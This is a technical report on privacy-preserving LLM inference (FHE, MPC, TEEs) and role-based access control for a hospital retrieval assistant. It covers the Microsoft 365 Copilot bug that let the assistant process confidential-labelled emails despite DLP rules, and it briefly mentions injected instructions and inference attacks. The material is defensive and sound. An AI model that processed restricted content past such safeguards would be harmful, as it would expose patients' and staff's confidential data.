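Many systems described as performing encrypted inference encrypt less than a customer might expect, or change the model to make it easier to run. Al Badawi and colleagues found that only 20% of the implementations they surveyed ran a standard, unmodified model and kept the entire prompt encrypted.

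Park and colleagues state that they encrypt only the last 128 of the 4,096 input tokens, so the operator can read the other 3,968, or 97%. Their design suits a prompt with a long public part and a short private one, such as a published treatment guideline followed by a few facts about one patient. Even then, the choice of guideline may reveal the diagnosis. Most of the text in the hospital's usual prompts is retrieved patient notes, so the design would protect the doctor's question but expose the notes.

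Encrypting all 4,096 tokens would mean 32 times as many encrypted tokens and about 16 times as many encrypted pairs for the model to compare. If the time to the first token grew only 16-fold, it would be more than 20 minutes.

A system could also encrypt only some of the model's layers. What the operator can read then depends on which layers they are:

- If the server runs the first layers unencrypted, it needs the prompt in readable form.
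- If it runs the last layers unencrypted, it computes readable scores for the next token, so the operator can follow the answer as the model writes it.
- If it encrypts only the first and last layers, the client has to decrypt the numbers in between and send them to the server in readable form. The operator also has the weights and can try to rebuild the text from these numbers, much as Luo and colleagues rebuilt prompts from a stolen cache.

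This kind of partial encryption may make an attack more laborious, but it doesn't provide the guarantee of FHE. A very high claimed speed is a warning sign that encryption is only partial. A supplier that claims 80 tokens per second for "encrypted" inference with a model of this size is claiming about 2,600 times the speed that Park's team estimates, which is 33 seconds per token. The hospital should ask which tokens and layers are encrypted, and who holds the decryption key at each point.

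Even when everything is encrypted, the operator knows the length of the prompt, the number of tokens the server generates, the model and the time of the request. Jayashankar and colleagues explicitly exclude this information from their guarantee. FHE also doesn't hide the weights from the server, so a model provider that rents machines from a cloud company would still need another way to protect its model.

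Monitoring for misuse becomes harder too. A provider could run a scanner on the encrypted prompt, but the result would be encrypted with the hospital's key, so the provider would learn only what the hospital chose to pass on.

### What the hospital can't verify

FHE hides the hospital's data but doesn't prove what the server did with it. An operator who charges for a model with 8 billion weights could run a cheaper or altered model and return a properly encrypted answer. The client would decrypt it without noticing the substitution. Jayashankar and colleagues exclude wrong results from their guarantee, and Fan and colleagues assume an operator who follows the protocol and only tries to learn the input.

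The client also has to handle decrypted results carefully. Kanpak and Unat point to a known attack on approximate schemes such as CKKS, in which an attacker who obtains decrypted results can recover the secret key. Their design avoids this because the client never sends decrypted results back to the server. The hospital should therefore not include raw decrypted numbers in an error report to the cloud company.

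If the model's weights are public, the hospital can check the operator by mixing in test prompts and computing the correct scores itself. Encryption helps here, because the operator can't distinguish a test from a real question of the same length. If the operator cheats on a share f of all requests, t tests detect it with probability

1 − (1 − f)ᵗ

If f is 10%, thirty tests have about a 96% chance of detecting the cheating. The hospital has to allow for small differences in the scores because CKKS is approximate. Random tests are unlikely to catch an operator who cheats only once.

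Another option is to run the FHE software inside a TEE, so that attestation identifies the program and the weights. The TEE's slowdown would probably be minor compared with that of FHE. An operator with a stolen attestation key could still hide a swapped model, but the notes would remain encrypted.

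## Splitting the computation between parties

With FHE, one server does all the work on data it can't read. In *secure multi-party computation* (MPC), several parties compute a result together without showing each other their inputs. Each party holds a piece of the data that is meaningless by itself. Arithmetic on these pieces is much faster than arithmetic on ciphertexts, but the parties have to keep exchanging messages.

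In a multi-server design, the hospital sends pieces of Dr Weber's prompt to two or three servers run by different organisations. The client can go offline until the answer is ready, but if the servers collude, they can combine the pieces and read the prompt. In a two-party design, the parties are the hospital's client and the model provider's server. There is no second server to collude with, but the client must take part in the computation from start to finish. With FHE, a single server can do the computation while the client is offline, and secrecy depends on a hard mathematical problem rather than on servers not colluding.

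Attestation can't rule out collusion, since two companies can exchange copies of their data without the hospital noticing. The hospital can make collusion less likely by choosing companies with different owners in different countries. Renting both servers from the same cloud company would give no protection against that company.

### Sharing a secret number

Suppose the client wants to hide the number 7 and all parties calculate modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits of every result. The client picks 62 at random and gives it to party A, then gives party B 45, because 62 + 45 = 107, which leaves 7. These two numbers are called *shares*. Neither share reveals anything on its own, because party A could have received 62, and party B 45, whatever the secret was.

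To multiply the secret by a public weight of 3, each party multiplies its own share:

- Party A computes 3 × 62 = 186 and keeps 86.
- Party B computes 3 × 45 = 135 and keeps 35.

The new shares add up to 121, which leaves 21, or 3 × 7. Neither party sent a message or learned the secret. Adding two shared numbers works the same way, so the parties can multiply a shared prompt by a matrix of public weights without communicating. Real systems use a far larger modulus and scale fractions as CKKS does.

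### Steps that need messages

If both factors in a multiplication are secret, the parties can't compute the product separately. The product (x₁ + x₂) × (y₁ + y₂) contains x₁ × y₂, but party A holds x₁ and party B holds y₂. The model multiplies two secret values whenever it compares queries with keys, because both depend on the prompt. It also does so at every weight matrix if the provider wants to keep its weights secret from the other parties.

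The usual solution is a *Beaver triple*, a set of shared random numbers a, b and c = a × b that the parties obtain in advance. They exchange their shares of x − a and y − b, so both learn these two differences, called α and β. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *EncFormer*, use the standard formula for the product:

x × y = c + α × b + β × a + α × β

Let x be 7 and y be 5, with a = 12, b = 31 and c = 72, the last two digits of 372. Then α is 95 and β is 74. The formula gives 72 + 2,945 + 888 + 7,030 = 10,935, and its last two digits are 35, which is x × y. The parties apply the formula to their shares of a, b and c, and only one of them adds α × β, so the result is still split between them. The differences α and β reveal nothing about x and y as long as the parties never reuse a triple.

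One exchange of messages is a *round*. The parties can multiply thousands of independent pairs in the same round, but a multiplication that needs an earlier result has to wait for it. Multiplying scaled fractions takes further messages because the parties have to bring each product back to the original scale.

Softmax takes many rounds. The usual first step is to find the largest score, and even this needs a joint protocol, because a party can't tell from its random-looking share which of two scores is larger. To find the largest of 128 scores, the parties compare them in pairs, then compare the winners, and so on for seven rounds. Zhu, Jin and colleagues count 18 rounds for one complete softmax in an earlier system, BumbleBee.

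EncFormer replaces softmax with (x + k)⁵ / R, where k and R are fixed public constants. This takes three rounds, one each for the square, the fourth power and the fifth power. Unlike softmax outputs, the results don't necessarily add up to one, and the model needs extra training for each task. On three text-classification tasks, accuracy was 0.65, 0.99 and 2.53 percentage points lower than with an ordinary model. The largest drop corresponds to seven answers in a test of 277.

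### Combining FHE with MPC

Many systems switch between FHE and MPC inside each layer, because FHE can multiply by weight matrices without the parties exchanging messages and MPC can compute softmax without long polynomial approximations.

Suppose the server holds an encrypted 7. It adds a random number, 55, to the ciphertext and sends the result to the client, which decrypts it to get 62. The server keeps −55, which is 45 modulo 100, so the two parties now hold the same shares as before. To switch back, the client encrypts its share and the server adds its own share to the ciphertext. The new ciphertext allows further multiplications, so the system doesn't need bootstrapping.

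Iron introduced such a mixed protocol for transformers in 2022, with models of up to 0.34 billion weights. PUMA followed in 2023, using three servers. According to *From Models to Services* (2026), it was the first system to run a model with 7 billion weights, at about five minutes per token. In 2024, BOLT improved the mixed approach for smaller models, and SIGMA reached 13 billion weights with two servers and a helper called a *dealer*. The dealer prepares keys that let the servers evaluate functions such as comparisons with few messages. In 2025, BumbleBee ran a 7-billion-weight model between a client and a server, and SHAFT computed softmax in a fixed number of rounds.

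### Time and traffic for large models

Das, Azad and Saxena (2026), in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*, collected these published costs of one pass through the model, which produces one token:

| System | Parties | Weights | Time | Data sent | What the time covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIGMA | two servers and a dealer | 7–13 billion | 23–38 s | 12–19 GB | online phase only, on GPUs |
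| PUMA | three servers | 7 billion | 164 s | 2.1 GB | second token, on a 20 Gbit/s network |
| BumbleBee | client and server | 7 billion | 832 s | 5.6 GB | whole computation, on CPUs |

The cost table doesn't list prompt lengths or the number of rounds, although both affect the time. At BumbleBee's rate, a 500-token answer would take 4.8 days and send 2.8 TB between the hospital and the provider. PUMA would need almost 23 hours. The estimate for FHE on eight GPUs was 4.6 hours, so avoiding FHE doesn't guarantee a faster answer.

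SIGMA's times exclude generating and delivering the keys, which take up 255 to 419 GB per query. At 9.4 gigabits per second, delivering them would take about four to six minutes, roughly nine times as long as the online phase. The dealer can send the keys before Dr Weber asks her question, but someone still has to generate, send and store them. *FuseFSS* (2026), a newer, similar two-server design, reports the time and size of this preparation separately, so readers can more easily take them into account.

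### Current mixed systems on four networks

EncFormer, published in April 2026, is a two-party mixed system for small models. Zhu, Jin and colleagues compare it with BOLT, BumbleBee and BLB, a mixed system from 2025. The times in this table are minutes for one pass of BERT-base, which has about 110 million weights, over 128 tokens:

| System | 1 Gbit/s, 0.3 ms delay | 400 Mbit/s, 4 ms | 100 Mbit/s, 4 ms | 100 Mbit/s, 80 ms | Data sent | Listed rounds per layer |
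|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOLT | 15.5 | 18.5 | 77.9 | 122.7 | 63.9 GB | 18 |
| BumbleBee | 4.3 | 6.2 | 11.6 | 21.3 | 6.1 GB | 18 for softmax alone |
| BLB | 2.5 | 3.8 | 6.6 | 13.2 | 3.5 GB | 30 |
| EncFormer | 2.1 | 2.9 | 4.6 | 8.9 | 2.4 GB | 7 |

EncFormer took 1.6 minutes on the fastest network and 6.0 minutes on the slowest to run one GPT-2 pass over 64 tokens. An unprotected GPU needs 4.5 milliseconds for the same pass, so even EncFormer's best time is more than 20,000 times as long.

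The effect of the network follows from a simple estimate:

total time ≈ computation + data ÷ bandwidth + round trips × delay

EncFormer's 2.4 GB (19.2 gigabits) takes about 19 seconds to send at 1 gigabit per second and 192 seconds at 100 megabits per second. The extra 173 seconds would more than double a 2.1-minute run. The published increase is slightly smaller, about 150 seconds.

Network delay slows the computation far more than the listed round counts suggest. Seven rounds in each of 12 layers make 84 rounds, so raising the delay from 4 to 80 milliseconds should add about 6 seconds. The published time rises by 4.3 minutes, which corresponds to about 3,400 round trips. Each listed round is probably a whole comparison or multiplication, which may take many messages. BOLT also looks better than BLB by round count, but the same increase in delay adds 45 minutes to BOLT's time and less than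 7 to BLB's. A hospital should therefore compare times at its own network delay rather than round counts.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues measured the computation on one GPU and calculated the network time from the number of bytes and rounds, as earlier teams had done. None of these network times was measured between two distant sites.

EncFormer was also compared with two FHE-only systems, Powerformer and THOR, to test whether interaction between the parties is worthwhile. All three used the same FHE library and similar approximations. EncFormer took 180 seconds to run one layer of BERT-base on the fastest network and 218 on the slowest. Powerformer took 344 seconds, including 104 for bootstrapping, and THOR took 623, including 338 for bootstrapping. The mixed design was therefore faster even on the slowest network, provided that the client could stay online.

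### Which parties may cheat

A *semi-honest* party follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the messages it receives. A *malicious* party may send anything. In the example with the public weight, party B could add 10 to its share, and the result would be 31 instead of 21 without party A noticing. Tampering can also expose secrets if the malicious party sees how the other side reacts. Protocols that withstand malicious parties check for such changes, which takes considerably more time and network traffic.

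The timings for PUMA, SIGMA, BOLT, BumbleBee, BLB and EncFormer all assume semi-honest parties. PUMA also assumes that its three servers don't collude, and SIGMA assumes that the dealer doesn't collude with either server. Of the 62 systems that Das and colleagues reviewed, 55 assume semi-honest parties, four allow for malicious ones, and three don't make the assumption clear.

The semi-honest assumption is reasonable for a provider that runs the agreed software but might look through its logs. It doesn't cover an intruder who takes over a server and changes the program. Running each server's software in an attested TEE would make such a change harder to hide. Even if every party follows the protocol, they usually learn the length of the prompt and the structure of the model.

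### Which speed-ups are comparable

Zhu, Jin and colleagues report that EncFormer is on average 9.8 times as fast as BOLT, 2.1 times as fast as BumbleBee and 1.3 times as fast as BLB. But they took the other systems' times from the original papers, whose authors used different hardware and software. Those differences alone could explain the advantage over BLB.

In their analysis of October 2026, Das and colleagues examined how common this problem is. Their 62 systems form 1,891 pairs, and they counted a pair as directly comparable only if the two papers matched in eight respects:

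- which data the system protects
- which adversaries and parties it assumes
- the type of model and task
- how closely it preserves the original model
- which phases the reported cost includes
- whether the cost is spread over a batch
- the network
- whether the paper reports enough detail

Only 395 pairs of papers matched in the type of model and task. Of these, 277 also had similar fidelity to the original model, and 58 of those also matched in the adversary, the protected data and the phases measured. Only one pair, NEXUS and Euston, passed all eight tests, because one team had deliberately rebuilt the other's system. Even these two papers differ on whether the total time includes the client's preparation.

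In 1,798 pairs, the papers conflicted in at least one respect, most often in the adversaries and parties they assumed. The other 92 pairs, including BOLT and BumbleBee, had no known conflict, but the papers left out information needed to compare them fully. BOLT's paper doesn't state whether its reported figures are amortized over a batch, and BumbleBee's gives communication rounds only for individual components. A ratio between their times may be about right, but the published evidence isn't enough to confirm it.

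Batching can greatly change the reported time per query. NEXUS, an FHE system, takes 52 seconds per token when the time is averaged over 32 queries, but about 28 minutes for a single query. *MOAI* reports 2.36 minutes per input for BERT, averaged over 256 inputs, so the whole batch takes about ten hours. Dr Weber couldn't use that average to predict how long she would wait for one answer.

Network labels are also unreliable for comparing papers. *FuseFSS* assumes 400 megabytes per second for its wide-area network, over three times the speed of EncFormer's local network.

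Comparisons within a study are more trustworthy if the competing methods were run on the same software. EncFormer's advantage over Powerformer and THOR was measured this way, though only for one model and one FHE library. Such tests aren't always possible. *FuseFSS* reports that the script supplied with SHAFT failed on a GPT model.

Only one pair in 1,891 passed, partly because the tests are strict. If every missing detail counted as a match, 93 pairs would pass. A hundredfold difference between two systems can still be informative when their assumptions differ slightly. Das and colleagues also found genuine cryptographic progress in 49 of the 62 papers, but in every case something else had changed, such as the model or the hardware. These labels involve judgement. When a language model independently labelled the main source of progress, its labels matched the researchers' for about 60% of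 the papers.

### Trust and cost across the methods

Das and colleagues found that the largest model of conventional design run under full cryptographic protection has stayed at 13 billion weights since 2024. One system ran a model with 16.4 billion weights, but that model uses only about 2.8 billion for each token. Another system ran a model with 70 billion weights by encrypting only part of the computation. Das and colleagues extrapolate from published results to estimate that one fully protected pass through a 70-billion-weight model would take about two minutes with SIGMA's method, 27 minutes with PUMA's and 2.3 hours with BumbleBee's. SIGMA's method would also need about 1.4 TB of keys. These estimates are for a model more than five times the size of the largest one tested, so they indicate only the order of magnitude.

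Some faster systems split a model between client and server without cryptographically protecting the numbers the two exchange, or only shuffle those numbers. Das and colleagues cite attacks from 2026 that rebuilt inputs from split models and recovered weights despite shuffling. A supplier can therefore truthfully claim that no single machine holds the whole computation without offering the protection of secret sharing.

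A hospital also can't add MPC to an existing service by itself, because the provider has to run the protocol. Andreoletti and colleagues consider TEEs the option that can support confidential inference at large scale today. The cryptographic methods reduce the need to trust hardware, but each has its own conditions:

| Method | What the hospital must trust | Largest model shown | Interaction | Main cost |
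|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEE | the chip makers, the attested software and physical security | 229 billion weights | attestation, then an ordinary connection | usually a few percent of throughput, up to about 40% with unsuitable software |
| FHE | the cryptography, and the server to compute the right result | 8 billion weights | none during a pass, though the client may choose each token | computation, about 10,000 times as long |
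| MPC with several servers | that the servers and any dealer don't collude and that they follow the protocol | 13 billion weights | constant messages between servers | network traffic, delay and prepared keys |
| Mixed FHE and MPC with two parties | the cryptography, and the server to follow the protocol | 7 billion weights | the client takes part in every layer | computation, network traffic and delay |

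## Roles, permissions and the documents a model may retrieve

Encryption doesn't determine which of the hospital's own staff may read an answer. Access control does, and most organisations base it on roles.

### Users, roles, permissions and sessions

Ferraiolo and Kuhn (1992) first formally described role-based access control (RBAC) in *Role-Based Access Controls*. Businesses had usually relied on systems in which a file's owner decides who else may use it. Ferraiolo and Kuhn objected that employees often don't own the data they work with. A doctor may prescribe medicine, but she can't give that right to a nurse, because it comes with the role the hospital gave her.

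Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues (1996), in *Role-Based Access Control Models*, build RBAC from four parts:

- A *user* is a person with an account.
- A *role* is a job or function, such as nurse.
- A *permission* allows an operation on certain objects, such as reading the notes of ward 3.
- A *session* is a period of use in which a user activates some or all of her roles.

One list records which users hold which roles, and another records which roles carry which permissions. The system allows a request if at least one role active in the session carries the permission. For a session s with active roles r₁, r₂ and so on, this gives

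permissions(s) = permissions(r₁) ∪ permissions(r₂) ∪ …

where ∪ joins two sets. Suppose Dr Weber is a ward doctor and also sits on the hospital's complaints committee. If she activates only the doctor role, the assistant can't retrieve committee papers in that session, and neither can an injected instruction. The search program has to get her identity and roles from the login system. If it took them from the prompt, a clerk could simply type that she is a doctor.

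According to NIST, its role-based access control model became an American national standard in 2004 and was revised in 2012. The 2001 draft by Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues, *Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control*, requires every system to list the users in a role, but makes listing the role's permissions optional because many accepted products couldn't do it. A hospital should insist on the list of permissions too, because without it nobody can easily work out what a clerk might find through the assistant.

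### Hierarchies and separation of duties

Roles can inherit permissions from one another. In an example from Sandhu and colleagues, a physician has all the permissions of a health-care provider plus some of her own, and a primary-care physician has all of those plus a few more. Inheritance saves administrators from entering common permissions repeatedly. But it also gives senior staff broad access, and an assistant that searches with a department head's full permissions can put any of the department's documents into a prompt. The department head can avoid this by activating only a junior role for the session.

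*Separation of duties* keeps one person from completing a sensitive task alone. In the proposed standard, a *static* rule specifies a set of roles and a number n, and no user may hold n or more roles from the set. For example, the hospital could forbid anyone to hold both the role for ordering opioids and the role for approving those orders. A *dynamic* rule lets a user hold both roles but not activate them in the same session.

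Under the session rule, a user could still place an order, log out, and approve it in a new session. The dynamic rule that Ferraiolo and Kuhn describe prevents this by forbidding people to authorise payments they initiated. To enforce it, the system must check who made the earlier request as well as which role is active now.

Hierarchies can undermine these rules. If a head pharmacist inherits both the ordering and the approving role, she can approve her own orders, which the rule was meant to prevent. Sandhu and colleagues leave it to each organisation whether to accept this. The proposed standard counts inherited roles, so it would not allow such an assignment.

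### Attributes and relationships

Roles work badly when access depends on circumstances. If a hospital has 40 wards, 5 kinds of job and 3 shifts, and each combination requires different permissions, it needs 600 roles. *Attribute-based access control* replaces them with a rule such as "a nurse may read notes from her own ward during her shift". *Active Cyber Interviews NIST Scientists on the Next Generation Access Control Standard*, Daly's interview with two NIST scientists, describes a standard of this kind, in which access depends on properties of the user, the object and the environment.

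*Relationship-based access control* grants access based on links between people and things. Dr Weber, for example, may read a note because she treats the patient it describes. With roles alone, her hospital would need a separate role for each patient's care team. The rule depends on an accurate record of who treats whom, and a doctor who covers for a sick colleague may not be in that record yet. Hospitals therefore need an emergency override, with a log that somebody reviews afterwards.

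An organisation can combine these methods. Route Fifty (2011) reported on a draft revision of the RBAC standard in which a role would set the maximum permissions and individual circumstances could narrow them. At the hospital, the doctor role could allow access to clinical notes in general, and the treatment link could limit this to Dr Weber's own patients.

### What a role can govern

In a language model system, roles can control which models a user may call, which documents the system retrieves for her and which tools it may use on her behalf. *Role-Based Access Control for Cortex LLM Models* (2025), from the cloud database company Snowflake, describes how administrators can use roles to grant or revoke access to individual models, and can combine this with an allowlist of models.

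A hospital might restrict access to a model to protect its records as well as to limit spending. If it trains the model further on those records, some of their content may end up in the weights, where no document filter can remove it. Microsoft's *FineACL*, a research project on access control for models, describes the disclosure of such training data to unauthorised users as a critical risk. The safest simple rule is to let people use the model only if they may read everything in its training data. Researchers have also tried to train models to answer each role differently, but this gives a weaker guarantee.

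A document permission can apply to a whole file, a passage or, in a database, a single column. Column permissions could let a clerk see the date of an appointment but not the reason for it.

### Filtering before, during and after the search

Before anyone asks a question, the hospital's system splits its notes into passages. An *embedding model* turns each passage into a *vector*, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. A *vector database* stores the vectors with the passages' permissions and builds an *index*, typically a network that links each vector to some of its neighbours.

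When Dr Weber asks a question, the system turns it into a vector too. The search starts at a few points in the network and repeatedly moves to neighbours closer to the question, keeping a list of the best candidates. This is much faster than comparing the question with every passage, but it can miss good matches. With a longer candidate list, the search misses fewer matches but takes more time. The harness then copies the best passages, often ten, into the prompt.

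The system can apply the permissions at three points:

- **Before the search**, it selects the passages the user may read and searches only those. An index built for the whole collection may help little here, because the readable passages may not be linked to one another.
- **During the search**, it checks permissions as it moves through the network and collects only readable passages. This works best with an index designed for filtered searches.
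- **After the search**, it takes the best matches from the whole collection and discards those the user may not read.

All three keep forbidden text out of the prompt, as long as the check comes before the harness copies anything. They differ in how many permitted passages the user misses. Suppose a nurse may read 5% of the passages, and whether she may read a passage has nothing to do with how relevant it is. If the system filters the ten best matches afterwards, it keeps 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 passages on average. The chance that it keeps none is

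0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

so about 60% of her questions return nothing. To expect ten readable passages, the system has to fetch 10 / 0.05 = 200. Even then she gets fewer than ten about 45% of the time, and a 95% chance of at least ten takes about 310.

Zhong, Lentz and colleagues (2025), in *HoneyBee*, use the same relation in their model of filtered search. Recall here means the share of the best readable passages that the search actually finds. As long as the candidate list is short,

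recall ≈ candidates × readable share / results wanted

With 100 candidates, the nurse's recall would be about 50%. Recall rises more slowly after that, so doubling the list wouldn't bring it to 100%. Zhong and colleagues give 1,000 candidates as a typical upper limit in databases such as pgvector, an extension of PostgreSQL. At that limit, a user who is allowed to read 0.5% of the collection would find only five readable passages on average.

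Permissions based on treatment are narrower still. A doctor with 30 patients out of 200,000 may read about 0.015% of the notes, so a list of 1,000 candidates would include a passage the doctor may read in only about one search in seven. The hospital should therefore filter by permission before searching. If each patient has 200 passages, only 6,000 vectors remain. Comparing the question with all of them takes about six million multiplications, which an ordinary processor can do in milliseconds without an index.

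Permission and relevance are usually related, but Zhong and colleagues leave this out of their model for simplicity. A nurse who asks about her own patient by name will mostly match notes she may read, so filtering afterwards works better than estimated. A clerk who asks about a diagnosis will mostly match forbidden notes, so filtering works worse than estimated. The hospital should therefore measure recall separately for each role, using real questions from people in that role.

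Missing passages can do harm because the model still answers without them. If the filter leaves out a note about a penicillin allergy, the assistant may tell Dr Weber that no allergies are on record. *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (2026) notes that missing a permitted record in a clinical search can change a treatment decision.

### One index or many

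The system can avoid filtering by building a separate index for each role. A nurse may then read every passage in the nurse index, so a short candidate list is enough. But the database has to store a passage once for every role that may read it, and a user with several roles needs several searches.

Zhong and colleagues measured this trade-off on a million rows of Wikipedia text, with 1,000 simulated users and 100 roles. Their baseline was a single index in PostgreSQL with *row-level security*, which checks each row against the user's permissions. They also tested HoneyBee, their own compromise, which builds several overlapping indexes, each serving a group of roles.

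HoneyBee starts with one index for everybody. It repeatedly takes the largest index and moves the roles that would gain the most speed per unit of extra storage into a new one, until it reaches a storage limit. It keeps all the passages of a role together because search time grows only with the logarithm of the index size. Searching one index of a million passages takes about ln(1,000,000) = 13.8 units of time, while searching two of half a million takes 2 × 13.1 = 26.2. If an index serves several roles, the system still filters the results.

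The storage figures below are multiples of what the single index needs. The speed comparisons are for a recall of 95%:

| Permission structure | Average readable share | Storage, one index per role | Storage, one index per combination of roles | HoneyBee compared with the single index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy, one role per user | 3.6% | 3.5× | 3.5× | 6 times as fast with 1.4× storage |
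| Random, up to 3 roles | 5.4% | 3.8× | 74.9× | 1.3 times as fast with 1.9× storage |
| Company-like, up to 3 roles | 12.8% | 7.0× | 134× | over twice as fast with about 3× storage |
| Company-like, up to 9 roles | 28.5% | 7.0× | 408× | little to gain, even with one index per role |

The reported sixfold speed-up therefore applies to a simple role hierarchy in which each user is allowed to read very little of the collection. When users hold many roles and can access over a quarter of the collection, the single index does well because most searches return enough passages they are allowed to read.

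An index for each combination of roles was the fastest, but its storage is hard to justify. A million vectors of 1,024 four-byte numbers take up about 4 GB. At 7 times the storage, they would take up 29 GB, which fits in one server's memory. At 408 times, they would take up 1.7 TB.

HoneyBee can also work with an index designed for filtered searches, such as ACORN. When users could read about 3% of the collection, HoneyBee with ACORN was roughly three times as fast as a single ACORN index and used 1.2 times the storage. But searches were slower at 2.4 times the storage than at 2 times, which Zhong and colleagues attribute to their use of speed estimates designed for an ordinary index.

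These tests used synthetic permissions and general encyclopedia text. Each query ran once before the timed run to fill the database's cache, so a hospital's first search of the morning may be slower. The results for relative storage use should apply to real systems better than the search times do, since they depend only on how many roles share each passage.

### When a model does the filtering

Permission labels can be missing or out of date, so some researchers have tried letting a language model judge each request. In *ARBITER*, Lorenzo, Drago and colleagues (2025) gave a model a description of the user's role and had it check both the question and the answer. They compared this with a fixed filter that matches the user's role against labels on the documents. The test used 389 questions about spells from the game *Dungeons & Dragons*, where each class of character may use only certain spells.

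The fixed filter led to correct decisions in 90% to 92% of cases and the model-based checks in 75% to 85%, depending on which of four small models was used. With the best of these models, the model-based checks led to roughly 58 wrong decisions, compared with 35 under the fixed filter. Checking only the finished answer was especially unreliable, with an accuracy of 82% for one model and 52% for another.

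The fixed filter setup produced errors in about 7% of cases, either because the search missed the relevant document or because the model answered from its own knowledge. For example, the filter withheld a spell's description from a player, but the model had learned about the spell in training and described it anyway. This would rarely happen with patient notes, which a general model has never processed, but it could easily happen if the hospital had trained the model on those notes.

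### Permissions that are already too broad

A filter enforces the permissions set in the source system, even when they are wrong. Suppose somebody saved a list of staff salaries in a folder that every employee can open. Nobody noticed for years, because employees would have had to know where to look. Once the assistant searches that folder, a clerk who asks what nurses earn may get the list in her answer.

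The hospital should look for such files before it switches the assistant on. It can, for example, list all documents that more than half the staff may read, and log in with a clerk's account to ask about salaries, complaints and diagnoses. Some organisations also attach *sensitivity labels* such as "confidential" and forbid the assistant to process documents with that label. This gives them a second check that doesn't depend on who may open the file.

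In early 2026 that second check failed in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Microsoft's office software. Copilot summarised emails labelled confidential, although customers had set up rules to prevent it. Underhill's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls* (2026) dates the discovery to 21 January and reports that Microsoft confirmed the bug. Petri's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails Despite DLP Safeguards* quotes Microsoft's notice and traces the problem to a code error that affected users' Sent Items and Drafts folders. Inboxes were unaffected, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot*, but sent messages can include the text of emails the user received. Microsoft has since deployed a fix.

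Microsoft stressed that nobody got access to information they weren't already authorised to see, according to Intelligibberish's *Microsoft Copilot Was Reading 'Confidential' Emails for a Month* (2026). This is plausible, since the emails were in the users' own mailboxes. But the label meant that Copilot should not process the message for anyone. Similarly, a hospital may let a doctor read a psychotherapy note but forbid any assistant to handle it. The system then needs two permissions for every document, one for the user and one for the program. In the Copilot case, only the user's permission was still enforced.

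A label may also restrict the assistant in some products but not others. Briefly's *Copilot Chat bug bypasses DLP on 'Confidential' email* quotes Microsoft's documentation as saying that content excluded from Copilot in certain Office programs can remain available to it in Teams and Copilot Chat. A hospital can test for this by putting an invented word in a labelled document and asking for that word in every product that includes the assistant. Repeating the test after each update would also catch bugs like the one in January.

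### Summaries, cached answers and revoked permissions

Text made from restricted documents needs restrictions of its own. If the assistant summarises three notes and saves the result, a reader of the summary learns something from all three. The safe rule is that only people who may read every source may read the summary:

readers(summary) = readers(note 1) ∩ readers(note 2) ∩ readers(note 3)

where ∩ keeps only the members that all the sets share. If doctors and nurses may read the first note, doctors, nurses and clerks the second, and only doctors the third, then only doctors may read the summary. This rule can be too strict. A monthly count of admissions draws on thousands of notes that no single person may read, yet it may be harmless. Somebody with the authority to do so then has to release it explicitly.

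To save computing time, a system may store the answer to a common question and return it when someone asks it again. If the system looks up answers by the question alone, a clerk who repeats a doctor's question gets the doctor's answer, and the document filter never runs. The system should store the list of sources with each answer and check the new user's permissions for all of them before returning the answer.

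A search index can also hold outdated permissions. If the system looks up a nurse's roles for every question, her move to another ward takes effect at once. But when the hospital restricts a note, the index has the wrong permissions for it until the next update. The system can limit the damage by checking the ten passages it has selected against the source system just before it copies them into the prompt. Ten lookups take little time. This check removes passages the nurse may no longer read, but it can't add passages she has just gained the right to read, because the search has already left them out.

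Separate indexes complicate updates, since a change may affect several copies of a passage. HoneyBee can add or delete roles without rebuilding everything. In tests, searches were about as fast after administrators deleted roles as after a full rebuild, but became slower once they had added more than about five roles.

An open conversation may also contain text that the assistant retrieved before the permission changed. Removing the note from the index leaves that text in the context, so the system must also delete it there or end the session, though the nurse may already have read it.

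### Forbidden conclusions from permitted facts

RBAC checks each request separately, so it doesn't prevent a user from combining permitted answers to learn something she isn't allowed to know. Suppose clerks may not read diagnoses but may ask for statistics. On Monday the assistant reports four HIV patients on ward 3, and on Tuesday it reports five. If the admissions list, which clerks may read, has only one new name on it, a clerk can infer that patient's diagnosis.

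People could always infer confidential information by combining records, but it took effort. A language model can combine an appointment list, a pharmacy order and a room change in one answer, even if the clerk using it wasn't looking for anything secret. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury and colleagues, 2025) argues that permissions for generative systems must therefore limit what the system can infer as well as which data it returns.

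Refusing to give statistics about small groups helps only a little. If the minimum is ten patients, the clerk can ask how many people in the whole hospital have HIV, and then how many do if she leaves out everyone admitted on Tuesday. Both groups are large enough to be allowed, and the difference between the two counts is the number of Tuesday's patients with HIV, which is what she wanted to know. Another approach is to put two sources that are dangerous in combination under separate roles that no session may activate together. The assistant then can't join them in one answer, but a clerk can still write down the first answer and start a new session. Somebody also has to think of the combination in advance.

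A refusal can reveal that a document exists. Microsoft has announced that Copilot will display a message when a policy keeps it from using some content. This is helpful when the user is allowed to open the document anyway, because she learns that the answer is incomplete. But if the hospital's assistant showed a similar message to a clerk who asked whether a patient had psychiatric notes, the clerk would learn that the patient did. When a user isn't allowed to know that a document exists, the assistant should respond exactly as it would if the document didn't exist.

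## Making a model answer differently by role

Suppose the hospital trains its assistant further, or *fine-tunes* it, on ten years of discharge letters so that it writes in the house style. If some of the letters mention psychiatric diagnoses, the model may later reproduce one for a clerk, even though the document filter kept every note out of the prompt. The hospital can't simply delete the weights that hold the diagnosis, because training on each letter slightly changes many weights that other letters also change.

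The safest choice is to leave restricted data out of training, which works whenever the assistant can look up the facts when a user asks. Otherwise the model has to answer differently for different roles. The hospital can try to do this with instructions in the prompt, a separate check on questions and answers, different add-on weights for different users, or changes to the model's internal values while it runs.

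### Role instructions in the prompt

The easiest method is to add a line to the prompt, such as "The user is a clerk. Do not reveal diagnoses." It needs no training, and an administrator can change it at any time.

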